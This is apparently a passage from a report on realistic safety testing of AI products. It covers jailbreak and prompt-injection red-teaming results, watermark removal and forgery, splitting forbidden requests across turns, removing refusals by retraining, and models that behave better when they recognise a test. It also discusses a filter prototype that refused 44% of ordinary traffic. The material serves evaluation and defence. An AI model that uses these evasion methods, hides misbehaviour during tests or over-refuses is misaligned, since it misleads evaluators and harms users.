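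These scores do not mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of conversations with suicidal users. OpenAI picked the cases for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also estimated how much failures had fallen in actual use, so the two kinds of measurement can be compared:

| Area | Failures on difficult cases, August to October 2025 | Reduction on difficult cases | Estimated reduction in actual use |
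|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The difficult test cases correctly showed an improvement in all three areas, but in two of them they overstated how large it was in actual use. One would expect this if OpenAI built the tests around the old model's weaknesses and then worked on those weaknesses. OpenAI published how much the failure rate fell in actual use, but not the rate before or after the reduction.

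OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. It does not give the starting scores, so the 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

The same update dealt with danger that becomes apparent only across separate conversations. Someone might describe their despair on Monday and ask an innocent-looking question about medicines on Thursday. ChatGPT now keeps short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs for a limited time, so a test that starts each conversation with an empty history cannot measure their effect. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In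 ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

Researchers outside OpenAI also find that short tests are a poor guide to how models behave in long conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) notes that most multi-turn tests stop after three to ten turns, but cites a Belgian man's six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza and a case involving Character.AI that reportedly developed over several months. The researchers ran long conversations from 50 random starting points and found that a safe first answer did not reliably predict safe behaviour later. Their simulated user was trying to cause failures, so the result doesn't show how often conversations with distressed people go wrong.

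Length may not be the only cause. Cheng, Kang and Jiang (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested three leading models in long mental-health dialogues, using either a fixed progression of messages or messages that adapted to the model's replies. They argue that filters easily catch openly dangerous words, and that the greater danger is a model gradually crossing boundaries as it tries to be comforting. If they are right, padding a test conversation with fifty messages about gardening will not reproduce the problem, because those messages put no emotional pressure on the model.

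Even a second message can change a test's result. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) presented models with the possible answers to a question one at a time instead of all at once. Some models that first declined to answer later accepted wrong suggestions about as often as correct ones, in up to 50% of cases. Those models would have appeared suitably cautious in a test that ended after the first reply.

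### Sampling from past use

A provider whose product is already in use can take test cases from that use. OpenAI piloted this method before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a more developed version. The company took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the last answer in each. An automated grader then checked the rewritten answers for forbidden content.

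From this sample, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy. It also ran the procedure with GPT-5.5. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% of answers with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with the new model, while forbidden mental-health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. At rates this low, a grader's false alarms could outnumber the real failures, but much of that error should cancel out in the comparison because both runs used the same process.

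OpenAI checked the method by comparing its simulation of GPT-5.5 with the model's results in actual use. The median discrepancy was a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 12 or a little over 8. The discrepancies were larger for the rarest kinds of failure.

That is good accuracy for a forecast, but the sample was representative only in some ways. It left out conversations with images or other media, and users who do not let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The forecast also covers the model's answers before other safety measures act on them. The new model wrote only the last answer, so any drift caused by its own earlier answers could not build up. The method is therefore better at measuring failures in a typical exchange than the gradual failures that Cheng and colleagues describe.

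### Requests, languages and users

Failure rates can differ more between kinds of request than between models. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, gave 20 commercial models 250 prompts, 25 for each of ten safety policies. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, a gap of 34 percentage points. Average scores by policy ranged from 24.3% for privacy and impersonation to 95.7% for misinformation, a gap of 71 points. A test split evenly between these two kinds of prompt would average 60%, while one with nine misinformation prompts for every privacy or impersonation prompt would average 89%.

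Some of that gap may come from the prompts, which did not test every policy equally hard. Contreras, whose company sells the testing software, asked it for more explicit and challenging prompts about sexual content, while its sample misinformation prompts include polite questions about whether the moon landing was staged.

Results for a single product also vary with the kind of request. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the October 2025 model avoided forbidden output in 97.6% of difficult cases about emotional reliance but in only 70.6% of those about threatening harassment. Twelve of the 13 categories had improved since August, so an average over all 13 would have hidden the decline in extremism from 93.3% to 92.5%.

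There is less evidence on language. Contreras warns that a model may behave safely in English but break the same policy in a language with less training data, but does not measure the difference. A translated English test could measure it, but may not contain what people actually write. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons, an industry consortium, approached this problem in Hindi. Its main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture, so for hate and sex-related crimes MLCommons hired Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, which worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 1,000 prompts for each category.

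The right answer can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets stricter limits for users whom the company believes to be under 18. The model should not engage in romantic role-play with them, for example, so an answer acceptable for an adult may be a failure for a 15-year-old. OpenAI runs separate tests for these users in six areas, including eating disorders and emotional reliance, with the protections for minors switched on. In use, those protections depend on OpenAI knowing or correctly guessing the user's age, so the tests do not cover teenagers whom it mistakes for adults.

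### Files, tools and the rest of the product

Many chatbots can now search the web, read documents and act through other services, so they can fail in ways that do not arise in a text-only test. In a prompt injection, for example, a web page or file contains hidden instructions that the model may follow as if they came from the user. In the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1% of such attacks through connectors, which link the chatbot to outside services, but only 56.8% of those through search and function calls. The search attacks were stronger, which may explain part of the difference. A tester who had tried only the connectors would have had little reason to expect the lower figure.

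When a model can use tools, the tester should grade its actions as well as its final answer. A chatbot connected to an email account could send a threatening message and then politely apologize for being unable to help. The tests of connected services in the GPT-6 Astra card therefore grade both.

OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations without the product's other safety measures, to make sure the model's own behaviour is good enough. The resulting failure rate may be higher than the finished product's, because filters would have caught some of the harmful answers. It can also be lower, because a customer's system instructions may tell the model to stay in character, and a document search may supply harmful text that the model would not have written. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by a Singapore government agency, says in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* that connecting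 a model to existing data and software creates more places for something to go wrong.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) evaluates a whole product, a mental-health chatbot called Ash, using 20,000 real conversations. Ash combines the model's own training with a separate filter for signs of suicide and self-injury. Its developers trained the filter on actual use rather than invented examples, because people often express suicidal thoughts indirectly or reveal them only over time. A test of the model alone would leave out the filter, and a test with invented, plainly worded requests might make the filter look better than it is.

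### What happens to a watermark after sharing

The most important part of a watermark test takes place after the product has generated the content. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content lists ordinary operations that a mark should survive and groups them by what they do to the content.

In-place changes alter the values that make up a file but leave them in the same positions. Compressing a photograph, for example, slightly changes many pixels. The code also puts noise, filters, screenshots and changes of file format in this group. For text, the group includes replacing words with synonyms and letters with lookalikes from another alphabet.

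Cropping, resizing, rotating and mirroring move the contents of an image. A detector that checks the top left corner for part of the signal may check the wrong place after cropping, even if most of the signal is still there. Changing the pitch or speed of a recording can have the same effect. Text watermarks commonly make certain words more likely, and the detector checks whether those words appear more often than chance would predict. Paraphrasing a passage, or translating it into another language and back, replaces many of them.

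Other content leaves digital form and returns to it, as when someone prints and scans a picture, plays a recording aloud near a microphone, or films a screen. The code's term for this is the "analogue hole". The process usually alters the content in several ways at once, such as rotating it slightly, changing its colours and removing fine detail. Under the code, detection should also work when a user has altered only part of the content, for instance by blurring faces before submitting a picture for checking.

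To test all this, a provider would apply each operation at several strengths to both marked and unmarked content, and record how often the detector is wrong. Unmarked content is included because an operation might also increase false alarms. The results should state the strengths, because cropping 5% off a picture is a much easier test than cropping 80%, and the code doesn't specify how much cropping or compression a mark must survive.

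The code lists the operations one by one, but shared pictures often go through several. Suppose a detector finds the mark in 95% of compressed pictures, 90% of screenshots and 90% of cropped pictures. If the losses are independent, it will find the mark in only 77% of pictures that have been through all three. The actual figure could be higher if the same fragile marks fail each time, or lower if the damage accumulates, so the provider has to test the whole sequence.

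Text is likely to be the hardest case. The code requires two layers of marking for images, audio and video, but plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is the only layer. Text shorter than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, is exempt because current techniques are too unreliable at that length. A test consisting of 2,000-word essays would therefore provide little evidence about the short posts and messages that people share most easily.

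The code lets providers report results from their internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Two companies could both report that 98% of marks survive compression even if one compressed its files lightly and the other heavily. Deliberate attempts to remove a mark need separate tests.

### Standard prompts and real applications

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark that Ghosh and colleagues describe, is an example of a standard prompt set. Version 1.0 has 24,000 English prompts, half for practice and half for official grading. Each half has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, from violent crime to defamation. The prompts represent two kinds of user, one who asks openly for something harmful and one who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Each conversation has one prompt and one answer. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers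 cannot train their models on them.

Contractors wrote the prompts, and 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 of them for realism. The set is therefore somewhat realistic, but it was designed to cover hazards evenly and does not reflect how often people ask about each one. None of the prompts were recorded from real users, mainly for privacy reasons.

The even spread of prompts across hazards affects AILuminate's overall grade, which runs from "Poor" to "Excellent". A product earns "Excellent" if no more than 0.1% of its answers break the rules. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 harmful answers to the 1,000 prompts about suicide and self-harm, and none to the other 11,000. Its overall failure rate is 0.083%, so it earns "Excellent" even though it failed on 1 in 100 of the prompts that matter most to a counselling service. AILuminate also publishes a grade for each hazard, which is more useful to a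 counselling service.

AILuminate's grade for suicide and self-harm covers only part of what a person in crisis needs. An answer breaks the rules if it enables, encourages or endorses self-harm, so a curt refusal passes.

These limits matter less when comparing products, because every system gets the same prompts and the same grader, and grades below "Excellent" depend on how a system's failure rate compares with a reference system's. But MLCommons tested some systems through their developers' APIs, which can include extra filters. An open model running without its recommended filters may do worse for that reason alone.

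The AI Verify Foundation and its parent agency, IMDA, launched Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. According to the foundation, the pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist firms that tested their applications. Almost all the applications were already in production, though people checked the output of most of them.

The testers got the full application, with its data and its particular purpose, but this realism meant smaller tests. The testers spent much of their time deciding what to test and how. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most testers ran only a few hundred cases, though two firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands. With 300 independent cases and no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, which is too loose when a failure could cause serious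 harm.

The AI Verify Foundation reports that most participants had trouble finding or generating test data that was realistic and also covered unusual cases and attacks. Confidentiality and security rules kept some testers from seeing relevant data, the system instructions or even the application itself. Others had access only through slow or limited connections. Many could not see what happened between the request and the answer, so they had difficulty telling whether the document search, the model or a filter had caused a wrong answer. There were too few experts who could say what a correct answer looked like. The applications also gave different answers to the same input, which made the results hard to reproduce.

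Several of these problems come from the organisation's own rules and software rather than from testing technique, so a better set of test prompts would not solve them. Singapore made the pilot a permanent programme in July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). It used lessons from the pilot in IMDA's voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

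A standard test set and a test of the real application are useful at different stages. A company choosing between five models can compare their AILuminate grades cheaply. Once it has built a benefits adviser or a medical assistant on one of them, it cannot tell from those grades how the application will behave with its own documents and users.

### Rare and severe cases

Critics often object that representative tests miss the cases that matter most. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five. If the chatbot mishandled one in ten such messages, the tester would have a 59% chance of seeing no failures among the five. To collect 1,000 such messages by random sampling, the tester would have to go through about two million.

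The objection is correct about simple random samples, but a tester can include more of the rare cases and then give each one less weight in the overall result, a method called oversampling and reweighting. If a tester can run 3,000 conversations with the chatbot from the earlier example, a proportional sample would include only 30 very long ones. If three of those failed, the 95% interval for the failure rate in long conversations would run from about 2% to 27%.

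With 1,000 conversations of each kind, the tester would expect about 1 failure in short English chats, 20 in other languages and 100 in very long conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by its share of traffic and adding the results again gives an overall rate of 0.275%. The estimate for long conversations is much more precise than before, but the overall estimate is slightly less precise because the sample includes fewer of the short English chats that make up most of the traffic.

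The best division, known as Neyman allocation, makes each group's sample size proportional to the group's share of traffic times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's failure rate. Here that means about 2,330 short English chats, 435 in other languages and 235 very long ones. The standard error of the overall failure rate falls from 0.094 to 0.071 percentage points. A proportional sample would need 5,300 conversations to be as precise. The tester needs rough failure rates to calculate the division, and can get them from a small first round of testing.

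Reweighting works only if the tester picks cases at random within each group. OpenAI chose its difficult conversations because they were likely to cause failures. The 9% failure rate on those conversations therefore does not describe typical messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, and multiplying it by the share of messages with such signs (0.05%) would not show how often failures happen in use. OpenAI had good reason to make these tests hard, because newer models scored close to perfect on its older standard set.

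The weights can also be wrong. A provider uses a classifier to estimate how common suicidal messages are, and the classifier's false alarms may outnumber its correct detections, as in the watermark example. OpenAI says that small differences in how it measures such conversations can change its figures considerably. If the true share were 0.1% instead of 0.05%, these messages would contribute twice as many failures to the total. A kind of request that nobody has noticed has no weight, so testers still need to search for new failures without knowing how common they are.

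A weighted average also counts all failures equally, so a crude joke affects it as much as instructions for suicide. The provider should publish the failure rate for severe harms, and the number of cases it is based on, next to the overall rate.

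## Ordinary use and deliberate misuse

Weighting test results by actual use gives a good forecast of how often a safety measure will fail when each kind of request makes up a fairly steady share of traffic. The forecast doesn't hold for deliberate misuse, because people who want to defeat the measure search for requests on which it fails and then send only those. If an image generator produces a forbidden picture for 1 risky request in 10,000, most users will never see one, but someone who has found the right wording may get one nearly every time.

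Tests therefore need to separate four situations, shown here for a generator that must not make intimate images of real people.

| Situation | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | A user asks for a birthday card | False alarm rate and failure rate over typical requests |
| Accidental triggering | A user asks for a colleague at a beach party and gets a naked figure | Failure rate over typical requests |
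| Foreseeable misuse by ordinary users | A teenager asks for a nude classmate and rewords the request after each refusal | Share of such users who succeed |
| Determined attack | A business tries thousands of requests from hundreds of accounts | Time, money and skill needed to succeed |

An average failure rate describes normal use and accidental triggering well, because these users aren't trying to cause failures. If 2 in 100,000 randomly sampled requests produce accidental nudity, the next million should produce about 20 cases. The failure rate under a determined attack can't be forecast this way because it depends mostly on how hard the attacker has worked, so the effort needed to defeat the safety measure is a more useful figure.

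The teenager makes few attempts, and they need no special skill. A tester could recruit ordinary adults, give each ten minutes to try to get a forbidden image, and report how many succeeded.

### Fifty tries at a 1% failure rate

A user who makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of getting past the safety measures, has about a 39% chance of at least one success, because the chance that all 50 fail is 0.99^50, or about 0.605. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

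The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same 1% chance, whatever happened before, and this is often false. A 1% average may combine requests that sometimes get through with others that never do. If one forbidden request in ten gets through 10% of the time and the other nine never do, the average is still 1%, but a user who picks one request at random and repeats it 50 times has only about a 10% chance of success.

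Users also learn from refusals, which makes success more likely. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each attempt, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed about 83% of the time. If the chance stays at 1%, a provider that closes the account after ten attempts cuts the overall chance of success from 39% to just under 10%, unless the user opens another account.

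So the same 1% could mean a 10% or an 83% chance of success over 50 attempts. To measure what persistent users can achieve, a tester has to let people try repeatedly and count the users who succeed.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Many tests use a fixed attack set, a collection of prompts that got past the safety measures of earlier models. Such a set is cheap to run, gives comparable results, and makes a good regression test. But the developer may have trained the safety measure on the same or similar prompts. A fixed set also doesn't test the measure against an adaptive attacker, who studies it and changes the attack according to how it responds.

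In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers used programs that repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

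One defence, MetaSecAlign, trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in documents and web pages. Its developers had reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested also failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%.

Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different instruction and checks whether it takes the same actions. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this design and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

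On a selection of the scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. This means that somebody in a large group could defeat each defence, not that a typical participant could defeat them all.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to defeat. They tested mostly research proposals, usually one at a time. Their results are strong evidence that readers can learn little about determined attackers from a near-zero score on a fixed attack set, but much weaker evidence about the teenager. The researchers consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

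Newer commercial models show a similar gap. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. Three other models voted on each apparent success. The two tested models blocked nearly all the requests with fixed disguises, and most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adapted to the models' answers.

### Constitutional Classifiers

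The best-documented series of adversarial tests concerns Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic developed against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses this list to write examples that train one filter to check requests and another to check answers. The answer filter scores each answer as the protected model writes it and can stop the model midway.

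In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. They set ten questions and invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

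None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no participant answered more than six questions, even across several reports. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter detected harmful content. A test of the filter alone would have missed that error.

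Only 4 reports included an acceptable answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. This kind of variation in difficulty makes the simple retry calculation unreliable.

In an illustrative estimate, Sharma and colleagues treat a harmful project as a chain of steps and assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer for 60% of them. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all steps of a ten-step project would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But a method that works on one step is likely to work on similar ones, so the true chance could be much higher.

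The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The researchers then built an improved version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it with 10,000 machine-written attacks. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of these attacks succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. They also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

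The filters' best figures came from different versions, and no single version had both withstood thousands of hours of attack and refused almost nothing harmless. People had attacked the prototype, which had a 44% refusal rate, while the improved version had faced only automated attacks. When its rules covered the prototype's full range of weapons, the improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic.

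Anthropic then held a public challenge, from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. For five days nobody got answers to all eight questions. In the last two days four participants did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

Four successes in 300,000 chats would be a failure rate of about 0.001%, but this low rate is almost no help in predicting what the winners could do next, since a universal jailbreak also works on new questions. The timing of the successes is more informative, because a challenge that ended on the fifth day would have recorded none against the same filters.

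The conditions helped the participants in two ways. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in actual use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as it found them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes three successors. The first checks each answer together with the request that led to it, because attackers had found ways to make either one look harmless alone. The second screens exchanges with a filter that uses little compute and passes suspicious ones to a filter that uses more. The final version replaces the low-compute filter with a calculation on the protected model's internal signals. Paid testers tried to get each system to answer eight questions, and the researchers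 counted a serious flaw when a single attack method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five.

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
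| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. Its filters use far less computation than those in the earlier designs. The evidence that it is also harder to defeat is weaker than it appears in the table. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

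A footnote in the paper gives a further reason for caution. Testers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the version with a low-compute filter and a high-compute one, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The programme's result therefore held only for its own, less skilled testers.

### Hours and dollars

Even if skilled attackers nearly always succeed eventually, testers can compare how long they take. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. For the later system, they had to invent a new method, which took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

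This is real progress, but the comparison covers only two systems in one of the best-defended fields. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, often much faster for requests outside biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The time needed to find a jailbreak depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into its safety measures. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team says this time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours across different providers' latest models.

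The 2026 figures concern cyberattacks. The institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safety measures, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours. The earlier 7-hour result came from a test of a different kind of request, so the shorter time doesn't mean that protection had fallen.

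The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them. The institute expected further testing to uncover similar attacks.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI measured effort in dollars. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four models, plus 500 put together by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

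| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a lower limit of about $14,000 on the cost of breaking the two models that withstood its attacks. That limit applies to someone using FAR.AI's toolkit, which deliberately leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. The AI Security Institute's experts used adaptive attacks and found universal jailbreaks for pre-release versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's corrections may explain part of the difference, but the toolkit's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol mainly shows that the model resists known techniques and their combinations.

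The share of attacks a model blocks also doesn't measure how many hours an expert would need to get past its safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, a large improvement over the 59% that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses on the same tests. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says it relied on internal and external attack exercises as well as offline tests.

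### Removing and forging watermarks

Compression and cropping damage a watermark by accident. An attacker can also try to remove the mark from a synthetic picture so that the detector misses it, or to forge the mark on a genuine photograph so that the detector gives a false positive. A forged mark might lead a newspaper to dismiss an authentic photograph of a crime as AI-generated, or to blame a company for an offensive image that its model never made.

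A watermark detector can have a low false alarm rate on ordinary photographs and still accept many forgeries, because forgers deliberately add the mark. For example, it might wrongly find a mark in 1 of 10,000 unmarked photographs but accept half of all forged marks. In an experiment described in *Reject and Report* (2026), one watermarking scheme accepted up to 46% of the forgeries made with one technique. The forgeries it rejected lost their watermark completely, so they looked like any other unmarked picture and the owner could not tell that anyone had attempted a forgery.

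A test of watermark removal needs to measure image quality as well as whether the watermark is gone, since anyone can remove a watermark by ruining the image. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) reports both. It measures removal by the share of the watermark's hidden bits that a detector still reads correctly, where guessing would get about half right. The attack removed most of the hidden information while keeping image quality high, and the same approach could also add a watermark to a new image.

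The attacker's knowledge also affects watermark removal. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) cites "Erasing the Invisible", a removal contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, in which attackers who knew the watermarking method but not its secret key removed marks more successfully than those who did not know the method. According to *MarkNull* (2026), existing removal attacks carry over poorly from one scheme to another. A provider that tests a new watermark only with attacks designed for other schemes may therefore get a good result that is only weak evidence of the watermark's resistance to removal. Someone who knows the new watermark's method has to design attacks for it.

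### Few attackers, shared methods

A sceptic might call this testing unrealistic, because hardly any users attack a product. Suppose a chatbot has a million users who each send ten requests, and 50 of them are attackers who get a harmful answer every time. Those 500 harmful answers add only 0.005 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A provider that concentrates on stopping attackers may neglect failures that affect many more users, and it may also block harmless requests. The prototype that refused 44% of traffic is an extreme example.

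Once one person finds a way around a safety measure, many others can use it. If an expert spends 40 hours finding a method and posts it online, and 10,000 people then use it in five minutes each, the expert's work adds only about 14 seconds to the average effort per user. The AI Security Institute's 10-minute result is an example, since whoever published the weakness had already done most of the work. Testers should therefore report both the effort to discover a method and the effort to reuse it.

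Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker whom one model refuses could look for another that complies. Strong protection on three products does little to stop someone who is willing to use a less protected fourth, unless the first three can do something the fourth can't.

Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques instead of copying them because they expected providers to have blocked the exact prompts in wide circulation. A hosted provider can shorten the useful life of a shared method by blocking such prompts, but the underlying idea often still works, and a reader with some skill can build a new version from it.

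Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that takes these points into account. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can obtain it. A public method gets the top score for availability, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted person has kept confidential, gets zero. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero overall. A jailbreak that made a model find a famous software flaw would have been serious in 2021, when nobody else knew about it, but would be trivial now that every scanner detects the flaw.

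An agreed scale might also help with disputes about what counts as a successful jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. In its draft, Anthropic is proposing how to judge faults in its own product, so outside researchers would need to be able to check the scores.

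The sceptic is right about the average, and that ordinary users suffer from excessive caution. The objection is persuasive where the harm is mild, such as getting a chatbot to swear. It fails for weapons, where a single success may be too many, and for fake nudes, where one pupil can devise a method that then spreads through a school.

### Three hard cases

EU law ties "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to predictable human behaviour. Testers have to decide what counts as such misuse, and three common practices show how difficult that can be.

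Nearly everyone rewords refused requests, often for good reasons. A medical illustrator whose permitted request is wrongly refused has good reason to try again, so rewording is not a sign of bad intent. A few attempts by hand are foreseeable, and a test that stops at the first refusal leaves out normal behaviour. Using a program to send thousands of variations should be classed as a determined attack.

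The grader also has to check the answer to the reworded request. In the Constitutional Classifiers bounty, some of the best-scoring reports replaced a forbidden question with a harmless-sounding one. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the resulting answers were much less useful than their scores implied. Counting such answers as failures would make the product look less safe than it is and push the provider towards blocking ordinary chemistry.

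A user can also split a request over several turns. People often ask follow-up questions or edit a picture step by step, and they may not have planned the final result. A filter that examines each message separately can miss that result whether or not the user intended it. Because people often work this way, splitting within one conversation is foreseeable, and a provider should test for it with whole conversations. The successor filters that Cunningham and colleagues describe respond to similar but deliberate attacks, in which people scattered a forbidden request through harmless material.

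Splitting a task across separate conversations takes more planning, and splitting it across several accounts takes even more. OpenAI says it made Astra's safety measures better at taking earlier conversations into account. Parts of a task sent from unconnected accounts are harder to put together, and in that case the relevant measure is how much effort it takes to get and keep the accounts.

Retraining downloaded weights is the hardest case to classify. Very few users of an open-weight model will retrain it, which suggests that those who do are determined attackers. But the AI Security Institute finds that removing the refusals is cheap, and one person can then publish the altered file for everyone else to download.

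Retraining a model to remove its refusals is predictable, since people have done it to earlier models and the cost is low. A provider might still argue that it can't be responsible for what strangers do to its model, but that argument is about how much it should have to prevent. Data cleaning has the best chance of surviving retraining. The institute reports early evidence that it can keep a model from acquiring dangerous abilities while preserving useful ones, though how precisely and how well it works is unclear. Before publishing the weights, a provider can remove the refusals and test the resulting model, because some people will use that version.

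## What stands in the way of realistic tests

A provider that knows how people use its product may still be unable to test it under the same conditions. The model may detect the test and behave better than usual, or the test may be illegal because it could produce prohibited images. A model that acts on real websites can harm people outside the test, and the conversations that would make the best test cases are private. Each problem has a partial remedy, but a remedy for one can make another worse. For instance, cutting a test off from the internet protects outsiders but may make the test easier to detect.

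### Models that recognise a test

A chatbot's refusals come from the same computation that processes the conversation, including any signs that the conversation is artificial, such as an exam-like format or an oddly easy opportunity to misbehave. If training has linked those signs to careful behaviour, the model will refuse more often in tests than in use.

A separate filter is less exposed to this problem because nothing in its training normally leads it to treat tests differently. It may do worse on real requests because they are worded differently, but more varied test prompts can reveal that. A watermark is less exposed still, because the software that adds it runs on every output, whether or not the model recognises a test. The final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ falls between the model itself and a separate filter, since it relies partly on the protected model's internal signals,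 which might change when the model recognises a test.

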